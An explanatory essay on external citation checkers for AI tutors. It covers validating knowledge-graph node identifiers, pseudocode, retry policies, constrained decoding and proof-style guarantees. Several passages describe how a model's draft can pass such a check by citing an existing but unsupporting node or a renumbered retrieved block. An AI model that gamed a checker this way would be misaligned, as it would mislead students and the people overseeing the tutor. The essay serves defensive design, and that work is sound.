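# Citation checkers outside the model: rejecting AI tutor answers that lack valid knowledge-graph citations

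## The proposal to put a checker between the model and the student

A citation checker is a program that sits between a language model and its reader. It looks up the sources cited in each draft answer, then either shows the draft to the reader or withholds it. In tutoring, the proposal is to check every answer against a structured map of the course material and withhold any answer that lacks valid citations to it. The checker runs outside the language model, so the model cannot overrule it.

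The proposal is meant to deal with wrong answers that come with false citations. For example, a student revising for a finance exam asks an AI tutor whether a higher discount rate raises or lowers today's value of a payment due in ten years. The tutor replies fluently that it raises the value, and cites section 7.4 of the course text. In fact a higher rate lowers the value, and the course text has no section 7.4. A student who needed to ask probably would not catch the mistake, and the citation makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

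Researchers call this kind of output a hallucination, meaning text that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in any source. A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next, and it produces references the same way. Section numbers, author lists and page ranges follow familiar patterns, so a model can produce a plausible one whether or not it refers to anything real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes these phantom references as correctly formatted and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until somebody looks them up.

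Some models invent references much more often than others. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, which is still too high to trust a reference without checking it. Some responses mixed real and false details. One gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with an identifier that belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

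Those models had to produce references from memory. A tutor that receives the course notes has an easier task, but it can still make mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports invented citations even from models with access to web search. Students also encounter errors in the substance of answers. In *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress report on a tutor for circuit analysis, one student complained that the tutor had marked an answer as incorrect even though it matched the one the tutor displayed as correct. The developers blamed hallucination by GPT-4o, the OpenAI model the tutor runs on.

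### Grounding, retrieval and knowledge graphs

The usual remedy is grounding, which means basing an answer on supplied sources instead of on what the model learned in training. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question. The system then adds the best matches to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, before the model writes its answer.

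Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, describe CourseChat, a tutor of this type at the University of Lethbridge's business school. Its developers keep course facts in a searchable index rather than in the model's parameters. When an instructor revises the slides, the new version must be indexed, but the model does not need retraining. Each passage keeps a link to its source file.

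Retrieval changes the material a model works from but does not control what the model writes. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt a record while processing the search results.

A knowledge graph stores course content in smaller pieces than a passage. Each piece is a node: a concept, a symbol, an equation. Labelled relations join the nodes, and a relation together with its two ends forms a triplet. Douidi, Megouache and colleagues (2026), in *EduAI Helper*, give the example of "Albert Einstein", "discovered", "relativity". In the finance course, one node might hold the discount rate $r$ and another the formula

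$$PV = \frac{C}{(1+r)^n}$$

for the present value $PV$ of a payment $C$ due in $n$ years. A relation labelled "appears in" would join the first node to the second.

Every node has a node identifier, a unique code that an answer can cite and a program can look up. If the formula's code is FIN-0231, the program only has to check whether the graph contains a node with that code. A program would have to interpret a citation to "Section 7.4" of a textbook, which may mean different things in two editions.

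In such a system, a citation is a node identifier that the model attaches to its answer or to one claim in it. The citation is valid if the identifier is in the set that the checker accepts. It supports the claim if the cited node, read fairly, states or implies the claim. A valid citation can lack support. If the tutor had cited FIN-0231 for its claim that a higher rate raises the present value, the citation would have been valid, but the node would not have supported the claim, which is false because $r$ is in the denominator.

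### The TEAS paper and its one-sentence suggestion

*TEAS* (Syed, 2026) proposes rejecting tutor answers that lack valid node citations. Most of the paper describes the Trusted Educational AI Standard, a set of requirements that an AI tutor should meet before a school lets students use it. The requirements are grouped into four pillars. Verifiability means a reader can trace what the tutor teaches to specific places in authoritative sources, and the tutor invents no sources. Stability means core knowledge stays the same across sessions and software versions. Auditability means an institution can inspect the system independently of the vendor. Pedagogical soundness means the tutor uses recognised teaching methods, such as asking guiding questions before revealing a solution.

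A citation checker mainly serves verifiability and does little for the other pillars. A program can look up whether a cited source exists, but deciding whether the tutor should have withheld the solution a little longer takes teaching judgment. Syed also points out that an answer with flawless citations can still do a student's homework. A log of checked citations would help an auditor, and a fixed graph gives the tutor a fixed stock of material, but checking citations does not make the model explain a concept consistently.

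To demonstrate the standard, Syed gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a prompt containing a knowledge graph. The graph was written as a table of a few dozen symbols and equations extracted from a short text on optimization. The prompt told the model to use only this knowledge and to list the identifiers of the nodes it relied on. The small model scored higher than larger models without the graph, and Syed concluded that the structured format had made hallucination "architecturally impossible".

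That conclusion does not follow from the set-up. The table was only text in a prompt, so the model could still write an identifier that was missing from the table or a sentence that no node supported. The judge in Syed's test gave the model slightly less than full marks for avoiding invented content. Syed concedes in the paper's limitations that the model was "instructed" to ground its responses but not "forced" to. Syed writes that a production system would need something like "a separate validation layer that rejects any response lacking valid node citations".

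The paper gives no further detail about the design. Syed neither built nor tested the layer, so none of the paper's results are evidence for or against it. Syed also doesn't specify whether one valid citation per answer is enough or every claim needs its own, or whether "valid" means that the node exists or that it supports the claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Syed sketches how an institution could audit a tutor's outputs: extract the cited identifiers, look them up in the graph, verify that the nodes support the claims, and flag discrepancies for a person to review. A short program can do the extraction and lookup, but verifying support requires a person, or a program that can judge the text as a person would, and the paper gives no method for it.

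Syed has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder and head of Metacog, which developed the Equation Grounder, the tool used to extract the graph. The paper declares this interest, announces the tool's release as open-source software, and cites blind scoring by a separate model as a safeguard. Readers have reason to treat the paper's claims for the graph with care. Its admission that a graph in a prompt enforces nothing is easier to accept because it goes against Syed's commercial interest.

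### Three places to enforce grounding

A developer who wants a tutor to stick to its sources can change the prompt, change the model's training, or add a program outside the model.

Most educational systems start with the prompt, because prompts take little work and anyone can edit them. *BLADE* (2026), a report on a university course tutor, describes system-prompt rules that restrict answers to the retrieved course materials, forbid dummy citations and require the tutor to say when evidence is missing. EduAI Helper, an assistant for teachers, queries a knowledge graph and adds the results to the prompt. Douidi and colleagues call the graph a semantic "guardrail", but they list automatic verification as future work. Widely available products also supply graph content to the model. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025) announced a connector between its education graph and Anthropic's Claude,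 and according to Learning Commons' *News & Updates*, the graph is now also available in ChatGPT for K-12 Teachers.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well chatbots follow a teacher's written instructions, using 900 conversations between 35 teacher-configured chatbots and their intended users. A language model, calibrated against human coders, compared each conversation with the teacher's prompt. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the prompt required. The researchers then wrote a better prompt wrapper aimed at the six most common failures and tested it with 200 college students, half of whom got the original chatbots. The mean number of these failure types per conversation fell from 1.406 to 0.489. The study covers problems such as skipped lesson steps and overloaded replies, so its rates do not carry over to citations, but it is a fair illustration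 of how better prompting can make failures much rarer without eliminating them.

Training aims to improve citations by changing the model itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* lists several attempts, including a fine-tuning method (further training on selected examples) that raised a standard measure of citation quality by 34.1 points, but still judges language models unreliable at producing bibliographic data. Progress has also been uneven. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families and finds that the newer ones cite far more, so users see more fabricated references per response. The paper conjectures that training with search tools taught the models to cite, and that they continue to do so when the tools are absent, but no experiment isolated the cause.

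Developers can also train a model to decline requests. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of its responses that included a reference, 21.3% were fabricated.

A program outside the model can control which answers reach the student, whereas prompts and training change how often the model writes a bad citation. Suppose a model invents a node identifier in one answer out of fifty, despite clear instructions. Better prompts or more training might reduce that to one in five hundred. A program that looks up every identifier and withholds the answer when a lookup fails blocks every answer with an invented identifier, as long as the program works correctly and no answer can bypass it. The model's error rate still matters because it determines how many drafts the program withholds.

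If the check is only advisory, it becomes another instruction to the model and does not enforce the citation requirement. *VReAct* (2026), a design for software agents built on language models, counts a check as verification only if the verdict comes from a different component than the one that produced the output, and the controlling program enforces that verdict. A warning returned to the model fails the second condition, because the model may ignore it.

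Engineers in other fields already use similar checks. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes business software that compares each extracted value with the source document and checks, for instance, that the lines of an invoice add up to the stated total, all without a language model. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tutoring proposal. It describes a question-answering system for legal and privacy documents and treats grounding as a "runtime control problem". The system accepts a citation only if it points to one of the passages retrieved for the question, and it applies approximate tests of whether the passage supports the sentence. If a draft fails, the model gets one more attempt, taking the failed check into account. If the second draft also fails, the user receives a standard refusal. The system involves no knowledge graph or students,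 but unlike the layer in Syed's limitations section, it has been built and measured.

Two kinds of error matter when deciding whether to use such a checker in a classroom. A miss is a wrong or unsupported answer that passes the check. A false refusal leaves the student without an answer when the draft was correct and supported, or when the sources could have supported a correct one. Both occurred in a small trial at Lethbridge, where Shapiro and Lindemann tested a candidate version of CourseChat in which a program checked quotations and source numbers and replaced rejected drafts with a fixed message. Of twelve answers, nine passed, including one that had turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. The program withheld the other three. Two of these lacked evidence and were rightly withheld, but the third was a reply to a follow-up question that the tutor could have answered.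 The developers did not put that version into service.

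## How a citation checker works, step by step

A basic citation checker takes a few dozen lines of code. In the pseudocode below, the program passes the model selected nodes for each question, and the model returns a draft that pairs each claim with node identifiers.

```
graph = load("optimization-course, version 3")
if digest(graph) != approved_digest: return MSG_UNAVAILABLE

nodes = retrieve(question, graph)
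if nodes is empty: return MSG_NOTHING_FOUND
accepted = identifiers of nodes

errors = []
repeat 2 times:
    draft  = model(question, nodes, errors)
    claims = parse(draft)
    errors = []
    if claims is missing or empty: add "unreadable draft"
    for each claim in claims:
        if claim.nodes is empty: add "claim without citation"
        for each id in claim.nodes:
            if id not in accepted: add "unknown identifier: " + id
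    if errors is empty: return the text of the claims

return MSG_NO_VALID_ANSWER
(on any crash or timeout: return MSG_UNAVAILABLE)
```

The steps follow the same order as Barua and colleagues' CiteGuard-RAG algorithm, but use nodes instead of text passages and omit its approximate tests of support.

The first two lines tie every verdict to one version of the graph. Instructors correct formulas and rewrite definitions, so an identifier that exists on Monday may be gone on Tuesday. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) handles this with a digest. It checks explanations of credit-card recommendations. An optimization program picks the cards, a language model explains the choice, and the checker compares the explanation with the optimizer's output. The checker turns that output into a small evidence graph, typically of 14 to 22 nodes, and computes a SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint that in practice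 changes whenever the data do. Before computing the digest, it sorts the nodes by identifier and puts fields and numbers into a fixed format, so that two copies of the same graph have the same fingerprint.

If the tutor logs the digest with each verdict, an auditor can later rerun the check on the same data. Comparing digests at start-up catches accidental edits, but not edits by an attacker who can also replace the approved digest.

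Retrieval comes next. Syed's graph was small enough to fit into the prompt whole, but Syed notes that a larger curriculum would need a search step, which can also fail. A graph allows a more controlled search than matching passages by similarity. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) describes a tutor built on a graph of 43 database concepts. When a student asks what a natural key is, rules classify the question as a request for a definition and match the phrase to a concept. The program then fetches the definitions of that concept and its parent, "key". Because the instructor has marked "natural key" and "business key" as commonly confused, the program also adds a note telling the model to distinguish them.

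The model's reply has to be in a format that a program can read reliably, usually JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. One claim might look like this:

```
{"text": "Theta is the model's parameter vector, an element of R^d.",
 "nodes": ["5", "32"]}
```

Syed's prompt also specified JSON, but with the identifiers in a separate field from the explanation. A program can check that the listed nodes exist, but it cannot determine which node supports which sentence, or whether some sentences have no supporting node.

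The checker needs a separate test for claims without citations. A program that only checks whether every cited identifier is in the accepted set will approve a claim that cites nothing, since an empty list contains no bad identifiers. VERITYGATE has this gap for two of the six claim types, because Gupta's parser fills in a missing citation field with an empty list and no later rule requires a citation for those types.

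The last line of the pseudocode makes the checker fail closed, meaning that the student gets no answer if the program crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the opposite choice for rule-based gates that inspect an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. If a gate crashes, the software logs the error and lets the action proceed, so that bugs in the gates do not block legitimate work. A tutor built that way would stay available during a fault, but it could show students answers that had not passed the check.

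### Four draft answers checked against Syed's graph

Syed prints most of the graph from the TEAS experiment, so we can work through what a checker would do with it. The source is a text on optimization, the mathematics of finding the parameter values that make a model's error smallest. The node identifiers differ only in their final number, so we use that number to name them here. Node 5 is the symbol $\theta$, node 8 is the symbol $L$, node 32 is the statement $\theta \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and node 52 is the equation $\kappa = L/\mu$.

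Suppose that the accepted set is the whole printed list and that a model produces these four drafts:

| Draft | Claim | Nodes cited | Lookup | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | $\theta$ is a parameter vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ | 5, 32 | passes | yes, with help from a relation |
| (b) | the same | 5, 30 | fails | node 30 does not exist |
| (c) | $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 52 | passes | no, node 52 has another definition |
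| (d) | gradient descent converges at the rate $O(1/t)$ | 8 | passes | no, node 8 is only a symbol |

Draft (a) is the intended case, though its support is less direct than it looks. Node 32 places $\theta$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of lists of $d$ real numbers. The words "parameter vector" appear in neither node, but in a text snippet attached to the relation between them. An answer cannot cite that relation because relations in this graph have no identifiers.

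Draft (b) makes the same correct claim, but the program rejects it because the printed list skips the number 30. The program then asks for another draft. If the model repeats the mistake, the student gets no answer, even though the graph could have supported one.

The numbering makes such slips hard to catch. The list uses 37 of the 53 numbers from 0 to 52, so a random number from that range would match an existing node about 70% of the time. If draft (b) had mistakenly cited 33 instead of 30, the lookup would have succeeded, even though node 33 is an inequality about smoothness. Random codes, or codes with a check digit, would expose far more of these slips.

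It is also unclear exactly what the graph contains. Syed reports 31 nodes, but the list has 27 variables and 10 equations, 37 in total. If 31 is correct, at least six of the printed identifiers are not in the graph, and the paper doesn't show which. This doesn't affect the paper's argument, but it would affect a checker, so the set of accepted identifiers has to come from the graph file itself, not a description of it.

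Draft (c) is based on a real error. One of the models that Syed tested without the graph defined the condition number $\kappa$ by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. The course text defines it as $L/\mu$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the function's curvature and $\mu$ a lower bound. The two definitions agree for quadratic functions but not in general. In one dimension the Hessian has a single eigenvalue at each point, so the eigenvalue ratio is always 1, but if the curvature ranges from 1 to 10, the course's $\kappa$ is 10. A student who learned the model's definition would get the exam question wrong. Syed argues that a model constrained by the graph could not make this error, but a checker that only looks up identifiers would accept it because node 52 exists.

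Draft (d) answers one of the five questions in Syed's test, about how fast gradient descent converges when a function is smooth but not strongly convex. The expected answer is $O(1/t)$, meaning that after $t$ steps the remaining error is at most some constant divided by $t$. The source text covers this rate, but it does not appear in the printed list of nodes or in the ten of fourteen relations that the paper prints. Syed's remarks account for three of the other four relations, which link symbols to the objective function and to the condition number, so the rate appears to have been lost when the software extracted the graph.

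A model that follows its instructions would find no node to cite for the rate, so the tutor would have to refuse the question. A less careful model could cite node 8, or add nodes 9 and 11 for $\mu$ and $t$, and its answer would pass because those nodes exist. In the experiment, the model with the graph scored 13 out of 15 on this question, but it also had the full course text in its prompt and could take the rate from there. Syed's proposed validation layer would have accepted that answer only if it cited a node that does not support it.

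The problem is that the graph mostly stores symbols. Of the 37 printed entries, 27 are variables, and two of the equations consist only of $f$ and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Only the remaining eight entries state anything. A checker can accept the other 29 as citations, but they cannot support a claim on their own.

### Which identifiers to accept

The example accepted any node in the graph. The pseudocode is stricter and accepts only the nodes retrieved for the current question. Barua and colleagues apply the same rule to text passages.

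The stricter rule is justified because a model that never saw a node's content cannot have based a claim on it, so the citation is a guess even if the identifier exists. The rule also catches more mistakes. For a question about $\theta$, a program might retrieve node 5 and the four equations linked to it, nodes 28, 32, 41 and 43. If the model then cites node 33 instead of 32, the citation fails because node 33 was not retrieved.

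Much of this advantage disappears if the system renumbers what it retrieves. CiteGuard-RAG passes up to four passages to the model as numbered source blocks. A model that attaches one of these numbers to every sentence, regardless of content, will always cite a valid block. Barua and colleagues have further tests to catch this, but a checker that only looked up citations would catch almost nothing. Keeping each node's own code, preferably a random one, avoids the problem.

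Under the stricter rule, retrieval errors turn into refusals. If the search misses the right node, the model can't validly cite it, even if the node came up earlier in the conversation. Follow-up questions are affected most. A question like "but why?" contains almost nothing to search for, and the relevant nodes are the ones used for the previous answer. An obvious remedy is to carry those nodes over to the next turn. Adding the immediate neighbours of each retrieved node would also help, but it would make the set larger and allow more accidental matches.

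Designers can also leave nodes out of the accepted set on purpose. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes systems that restrict a model to a list of desirable items and exclude, for example, items that are too old. A course could exclude superseded definitions and unreleased solutions in the same way.

### Who decides what counts as a claim

In the pseudocode, the model divides its own answer into claims, which weakens the rule that every claim needs a citation. The model can combine two assertions into one claim and cite a node for only the first. It can also include an assertion in the text without declaring it as a claim.

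VERITYGATE relies on the model to declare what each claim uses. Each claim is a record with six fields: a number, a type, the text, and lists of the evidence, names and figures that the text uses. The program checks only the lists, not the text. Gupta acknowledges this and limits the guarantee to the declared fields. In a small study with human raters, the text of one claim contained a phrase that was not on the approved list, but the model had left the claim's lists empty. The checker accepted the claim, but all three raters rejected it.

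VERITYGATE closes one loophole by showing the reader only the text of claims that passed, joined together. The model therefore cannot add an introduction or a conclusion outside the checked records. The result may read abruptly because no sentences connect the claims.

CiteGuard-RAG treats every sentence as a claim instead of relying on the model to declare its claims. A program can split text into sentences without the model, so an undeclared claim is much less likely to escape checking. The rule is awkward for a tutor, because a good teaching question such as "What do you think happens if you double the learning rate?" needs no source. A developer could exempt questions, but questions can contain assertions too. "Since a larger $L$ speeds up convergence, what should you do with the step size?" presupposes something false, and a checker that ignored questions would show it to the student.

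A third approach is to check the claims before the model writes the prose. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system that conducts experiments and writes research papers. The model first produces a plain outline that tags every factual claim with a log line, a score or a reference. A program verifies the tags before the model writes the paper. The team also checks the finished text, because paraphrasing and rounding can introduce claims that the outline did not contain. Similarly, if a tutor has a model polish a checked answer to make it friendlier, the program has to check the polished version too.

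### Checking names, numbers and types as well

Looking up identifiers is the first of VERITYGATE's four tests, which Gupta calls gates. The second requires every declared name to be on a list of names taken from the evidence graph. The third does the same for numbers. The fourth requires each type of claim to cite a matching type of evidence. For example, a claim that one card beats another for restaurant spending must cite a node that records the winner in that category. All four tests are deterministic, and together they take a median of 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims, while a model takes seconds to write a draft.

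Gates like these would help with two of the four drafts above. If the optimization course required any claim about a convergence rate to cite an equation, draft (d) would fail because node 8 is a variable. The model could still get around the rule by citing node 33, the smoothness inequality, which is an equation but does not give the rate. A list of approved terms might stop draft (c), since neither "Hessian" nor "eigenvalue" appears in the printed graph. But this works only if the model declares the terms. The list would also need much ordinary vocabulary that a graph of symbols lacks, or it would reject "learning rate" along with "Hessian".

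The number gate fits tutoring less well. It compares strings of characters, so VERITYGATE rejected 2400.0 where the evidence had 2400.00. A developer can fix that by converting both to the same format, but calculated results are harder to handle. If a finance student asks for the present value of $100 due in ten years at 5%, the answer is $61.39, and no node in the course graph will contain that figure. A strict number gate would block every worked example with new numbers. The program would have to redo the calculation, using something like the separate calculator that Khan Academy built for its tutor Khanmigo, according to Syed.

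### What happens after a failed check

When a draft fails, the program can ask for another one, remove the failing part, or refuse.

A retry works best if the new prompt includes what went wrong. VERITYGATE repeats the original prompt and lists up to ten specific errors, such as the name of a card that is not on the list. Barua and colleagues allow only one retry, to limit cost and avoid endless correction loops. Gupta also allows only one, because he saw no clear gain from a second retry with the only model he tried it on.

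Another reason to limit retries is that the program stops at the first draft that passes, so each retry gives a bad draft another chance to pass. Suppose the course graph has no support for an answer and each draft has a 10% chance of passing anyway. If drafts are independent, the student sees an unsupported answer 10% of the time with one draft, 19% with two, and 41% with five. Real drafts are not independent, and the feedback may well raise these percentages. A model told that node 60 does not exist can fix the error by rewriting the claim or by citing node 8 instead, and changing the citation takes less work. The retry prompt should therefore also offer the option of dropping the claim.

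CiteGuard-RAG gives two different rules for accepting the second draft. In the algorithm, the draft must pass the check, but in the accompanying description it only has to improve compliance. The algorithm's rule is safer, because a developer who implemented the other one could end up showing readers a draft that still fails.

Removing the failing claims saves the rest of the answer. After its retry, VERITYGATE keeps whichever of the two drafts has fewer failing claims, deletes those claims and shows what is left. This is reasonable for a list of facts about credit cards, but in an explanation one sentence often limits another. Suppose a draft says "Gradient descent converges on this smooth convex function. The step size must be below $2/L$ for this to hold." If the program deletes the second sentence because it has no valid citation, the student is left with the false claim that gradient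 descent converges at any step size. A visible gap would at least warn the student. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, puts a placeholder where a source is missing, although it enforces this rule only through its prompt. For a tutor, I would be wary of silent deletion in anything longer than a definition.

The last resort is to refuse, and the wording of the refusal matters. CiteGuard-RAG always uses the same sentence: "The document does not contain sufficient information to answer this question." That is accurate when the search finds nothing. But the program also sends it when the model has failed the check twice, and then it may be false. A student who asked about the $O(1/t)$ rate would be told that the course does not cover it, when the course text does and only the graph lacks it. The pseudocode therefore has separate messages for an empty search, a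 failed check and a technical fault.

Brisson and colleagues chose a more helpful message for the first case. If their tutor finds no material of the type the question requires, it sends a fixed message that restates what it covers and invites the student to rephrase. It does not run a looser search.

The refusal message should be fixed text. If the model wrote its own refusals, they would be unchecked output, and one might read "I have no source for this, but the rate is $O(1/t)$". Refusals can also be mistaken, so CiteGuard-RAG makes the model retry when it declines to answer despite strong search results. A log of refused questions could also help the teacher find missing nodes in the graph, for example if ten questions about convergence rates were refused in one week.

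### Showing the answer word by word

Most chatbots display text while the model is still writing it, which saves the user several seconds of waiting. A checker that judges whole answers cannot allow this because it needs the complete draft. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) examines this problem for filters that block prohibited phrases. The program cannot recall text that has reached the reader, so it has to check each piece before releasing it. Frost's program adds each new piece to the text so far and releases it only if the combined text contains no complete prohibited pattern.

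A citation checker has a harder task than a phrase filter, which can release text until a banned phrase appears. The checker has to hold text back until it finds a valid citation, and citations usually come after the claim.

Partial text can also mislead the program. Frost gives the example of a filter for the word "cat", which seems to find a match until the next piece of text turns the word into "cats". Similarly, if a piece of text ends after the digit 5, the citation looks like node 5, but the next digit may turn it into node 52, which exists, or node 53, which doesn't. The program has to wait for the closing quotation mark before it looks up the identifier.

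A compromise is to release the answer one claim at a time. Frost mentions SentGuard, a safety filter that holds back each sentence-sized unit of text until a classifier approves it. A tutor could do the same with each claim and its citations, but the program could then no longer reject the answer as a whole. If the third claim fails, the student has already read the first two, and the program can only stop or leave the claim out. In a derivation, that may leave the student with the setup and no result.

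The model could also write each claim's identifiers before its text, so that the program can look them up and then stream the text as it arrives. This works for a checker that tests only the identifiers, but not for one that also tests names or numbers in the text. Tutor answers are typically short, so waiting a few seconds for the full check is probably better.

### Constrained decoding: preventing invented identifiers

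Instead of catching invented identifiers, a developer can make it impossible for the model to write them. The technique, constrained decoding, works on the step at which the model picks its next token, the word fragment or group of characters that it adds to the text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software sets the probability of all forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the notation of Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*:

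$$p_c(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in A(y_{<t})]}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

Here $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the model's original probability for token $y_t$ after the text $y_{<t}$. The set $A(y_{<t})$ contains the tokens that can still lead to a permitted string. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for tokens in that set and 0 for all others, and $Z$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

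The software can store the list of permitted identifiers as a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. In Syed's graph, all identifiers share the long prefix. After the prefix and a 5, the model can write only a closing quotation mark, which gives node 5, or a 2, which gives node 52. It cannot write 53, even if it assigns the digit 3 a high probability. The software also has to handle tokens that span several characters, such as "52", and much of Xu and Bouyarmane's work is about doing that quickly.

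Long lists of permitted values slow down general-purpose tools, and providers limit their length. Xu and Bouyarmane report a maximum of 1,000 values for OpenAI and failures at about 120 for Google's Gemini, and they infer a ceiling of a few hundred for Anthropic from a time limit. They cite provider documents from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may have changed. Syed's graph would fit within any of these limits, but a graph of a whole degree programme would not. Restricting the list to retrieved nodes keeps it short, but the software then has to prepare a new list for every question. Xu and Bouyarmane's trie method prepared lists of up to 10,000 strings in less than a tenth of a second. Developers can use this method only if they control the software that runs the model, whereas a checker works with any model that returns text.

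Constrained decoding would have prevented draft (b), but it can hide a problem that a checker would have found. Suppose the model is about to invent an identifier for the $O(1/t)$ rate because no node covers it. Without the constraint, the lookup fails and the program withholds the answer. Constrained decoding forces the model to choose a permitted identifier instead, so the lookup succeeds even though the claim cites a real node that does not support it, as in draft (d).

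The remedy is to permit one more value, such as "none", and to treat any claim that carries it as failed. The model can then output "none" when it finds no source, although nothing forces it to do so instead of giving a real identifier. Brisson and colleagues use a related restriction earlier in the process. When their rules cannot identify which concept a student means, a language model chooses, and it may return only concept identifiers that exist in the graph. If it chooses wrongly, the tutor explains the wrong concept and supports the explanation with genuine course material.

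## What a deterministic check can prove

A few lines are enough to state and prove the guarantee that a citation checker offers. Let $G$ be the graph, $d$ a draft answer and $R(d,G)$ the rule, for example "every claim in $d$ cites at least one node, and every cited identifier is in the accepted set". The checker is correct if

$$\text{check}(d,G) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; R(d,G) \quad \text{for every draft } d.$$

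If all of the model's output passes through the checker, then the checker returned "true" for every model-written answer a student sees. If the checker is also correct, all of those answers satisfy the rule.

The guarantee does not depend on the model, so it holds even with a bad prompt, a weak model or a switch to a different model. Testing cannot provide the same guarantee, because a model that cited correctly in a thousand test conversations may still invent an identifier in the next one.

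Software engineers have used the same argument for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) describes two ways to get a trustworthy compiler: prove the whole compiler correct, or leave it unproved and run a validator after each translation. The validator compares the result with the source and reports an error if it can't confirm that they match. Leroy proves that if the validator is itself proved correct, the combination is as trustworthy as a proved compiler. This is attractive when the validator is much smaller than the compiler, as a citation checker of a few dozen lines is much smaller than a language model.

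Leroy points out that a compiler that reports an error on every input counts as verified, although it is useless. Likewise, a tutor that refuses every question satisfies any citation rule. The check can guarantee that students see only answers that pass it, but not that they get an answer.

A compiler's validator tests whether the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes, which is what the user wants to know. The analogy to citation checking fails here because a student wants to know whether the answer is true, and the citation rule only covers identifiers.

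### Five conditions for a cited claim

Suppose the student from the finance course asks whether the present value of a payment rises or falls with the discount rate. For a citation to show that the tutor's answer is true, five conditions have to hold:

1. The identifier exists. This fails if the tutor cites FIN-0913 and the graph has no such node.
2. The node bears on the question. Suppose the tutor answers "it rises" and cites the formula for future value, $FV = C(1+r)^n$. Future value does rise with the rate, but the student asked about present value.
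3. The node supports the claim. The present-value formula does not support the claim that a higher rate raises present value.
4. The node copies its source faithfully. If the software that built the graph flattened the exponent, so that $(1+r)^n$ became $(1+r)n$, then 100 dollars due in ten years at 5% would be worth 9.52 dollars today instead of 61.39.
5. The source is right. A textbook may contain a misprint, or a tax rate that has since changed.

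An identifier lookup can verify only the first condition. Relevance depends mostly on the search that selected the nodes, and support depends on the model. Faithful copying depends on whoever built the graph, and the source's accuracy depends on its author and the teacher who chose it. This is why the lookup did not catch the $\kappa$ error in draft (c).

A claim can be true even if its citation fails, as in draft (b). The conditions are about whether the citation gives the student a reason to believe the claim.

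Programs can test parts of the other conditions. Accepting citations only to retrieved nodes is a rough test of relevance, as reliable as the search. If each node stores a verbatim quotation and its location in the course text, a program can compare the quotation with the text at that location, character by character. This comparison is needed only when the graph or the text changes. The digest from the previous section can't detect an error such as a flattened exponent, because a graph containing that error still has a valid digest.

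Even if every claim meets all five conditions, the answer can mislead by omission. Suppose a student asks whether holding enough different shares removes the risk of investing. The tutor replies that adding shares lowers a portfolio's risk, and that the risk specific to single companies shrinks towards zero. Both claims are true and well supported, but the tutor leaves out that the whole market can still fall, so the student wrongly concludes that the risk disappears.

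A rule that checks one claim at a time cannot catch this, because neither claim is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose a measure of the whole answer. They call an answer sufficiently correct if it contains enough correct information to recover the right answer to the question. The portfolio answer would fail that test, but in their experiments a language model makes the judgment, and it can err. A teacher could add a relation such as "always mention with" between two nodes, so that a program can reject an answer that cites one without the other. This only covers omissions the teacher has foreseen.

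### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A program can most easily test whether a source supports a claim when the claim is a number. Solatorio (2025) describes a protocol for this in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a paper written at the World Bank with economic statistics in mind. Suppose a user asks how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024. A program fetches a record with an identifier, indicator, country, year, value and unit. The model writes its sentence and wraps the number in a tag that carries the record's identifier. Before the text appears, a verifier compares the tagged number with the record.

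A policy sets how closely a number in the answer has to match the number in the cited record. It can require equality, allow rounding, accept equivalents such as "K" for thousand, or tolerate a small deviation when the text uses a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the record contained 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69%. The policy required equality, so the program attached a warning to a number that most readers would call correct.

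Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. The proofs are short because the properties follow directly from how the verifier works. The most important property is soundness, which means that the verifier marks a number as verified only if it matches a record under the policy.

Soundness covers only the number, not the rest of the sentence. If the model writes that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% but tags the figure with the Philippine record, the verifier marks the number as verified because the two values match. Solatorio states that the guarantee does not extend to reasoning or non-numerical facts, and warns that users may think the mark guarantees more than it does.

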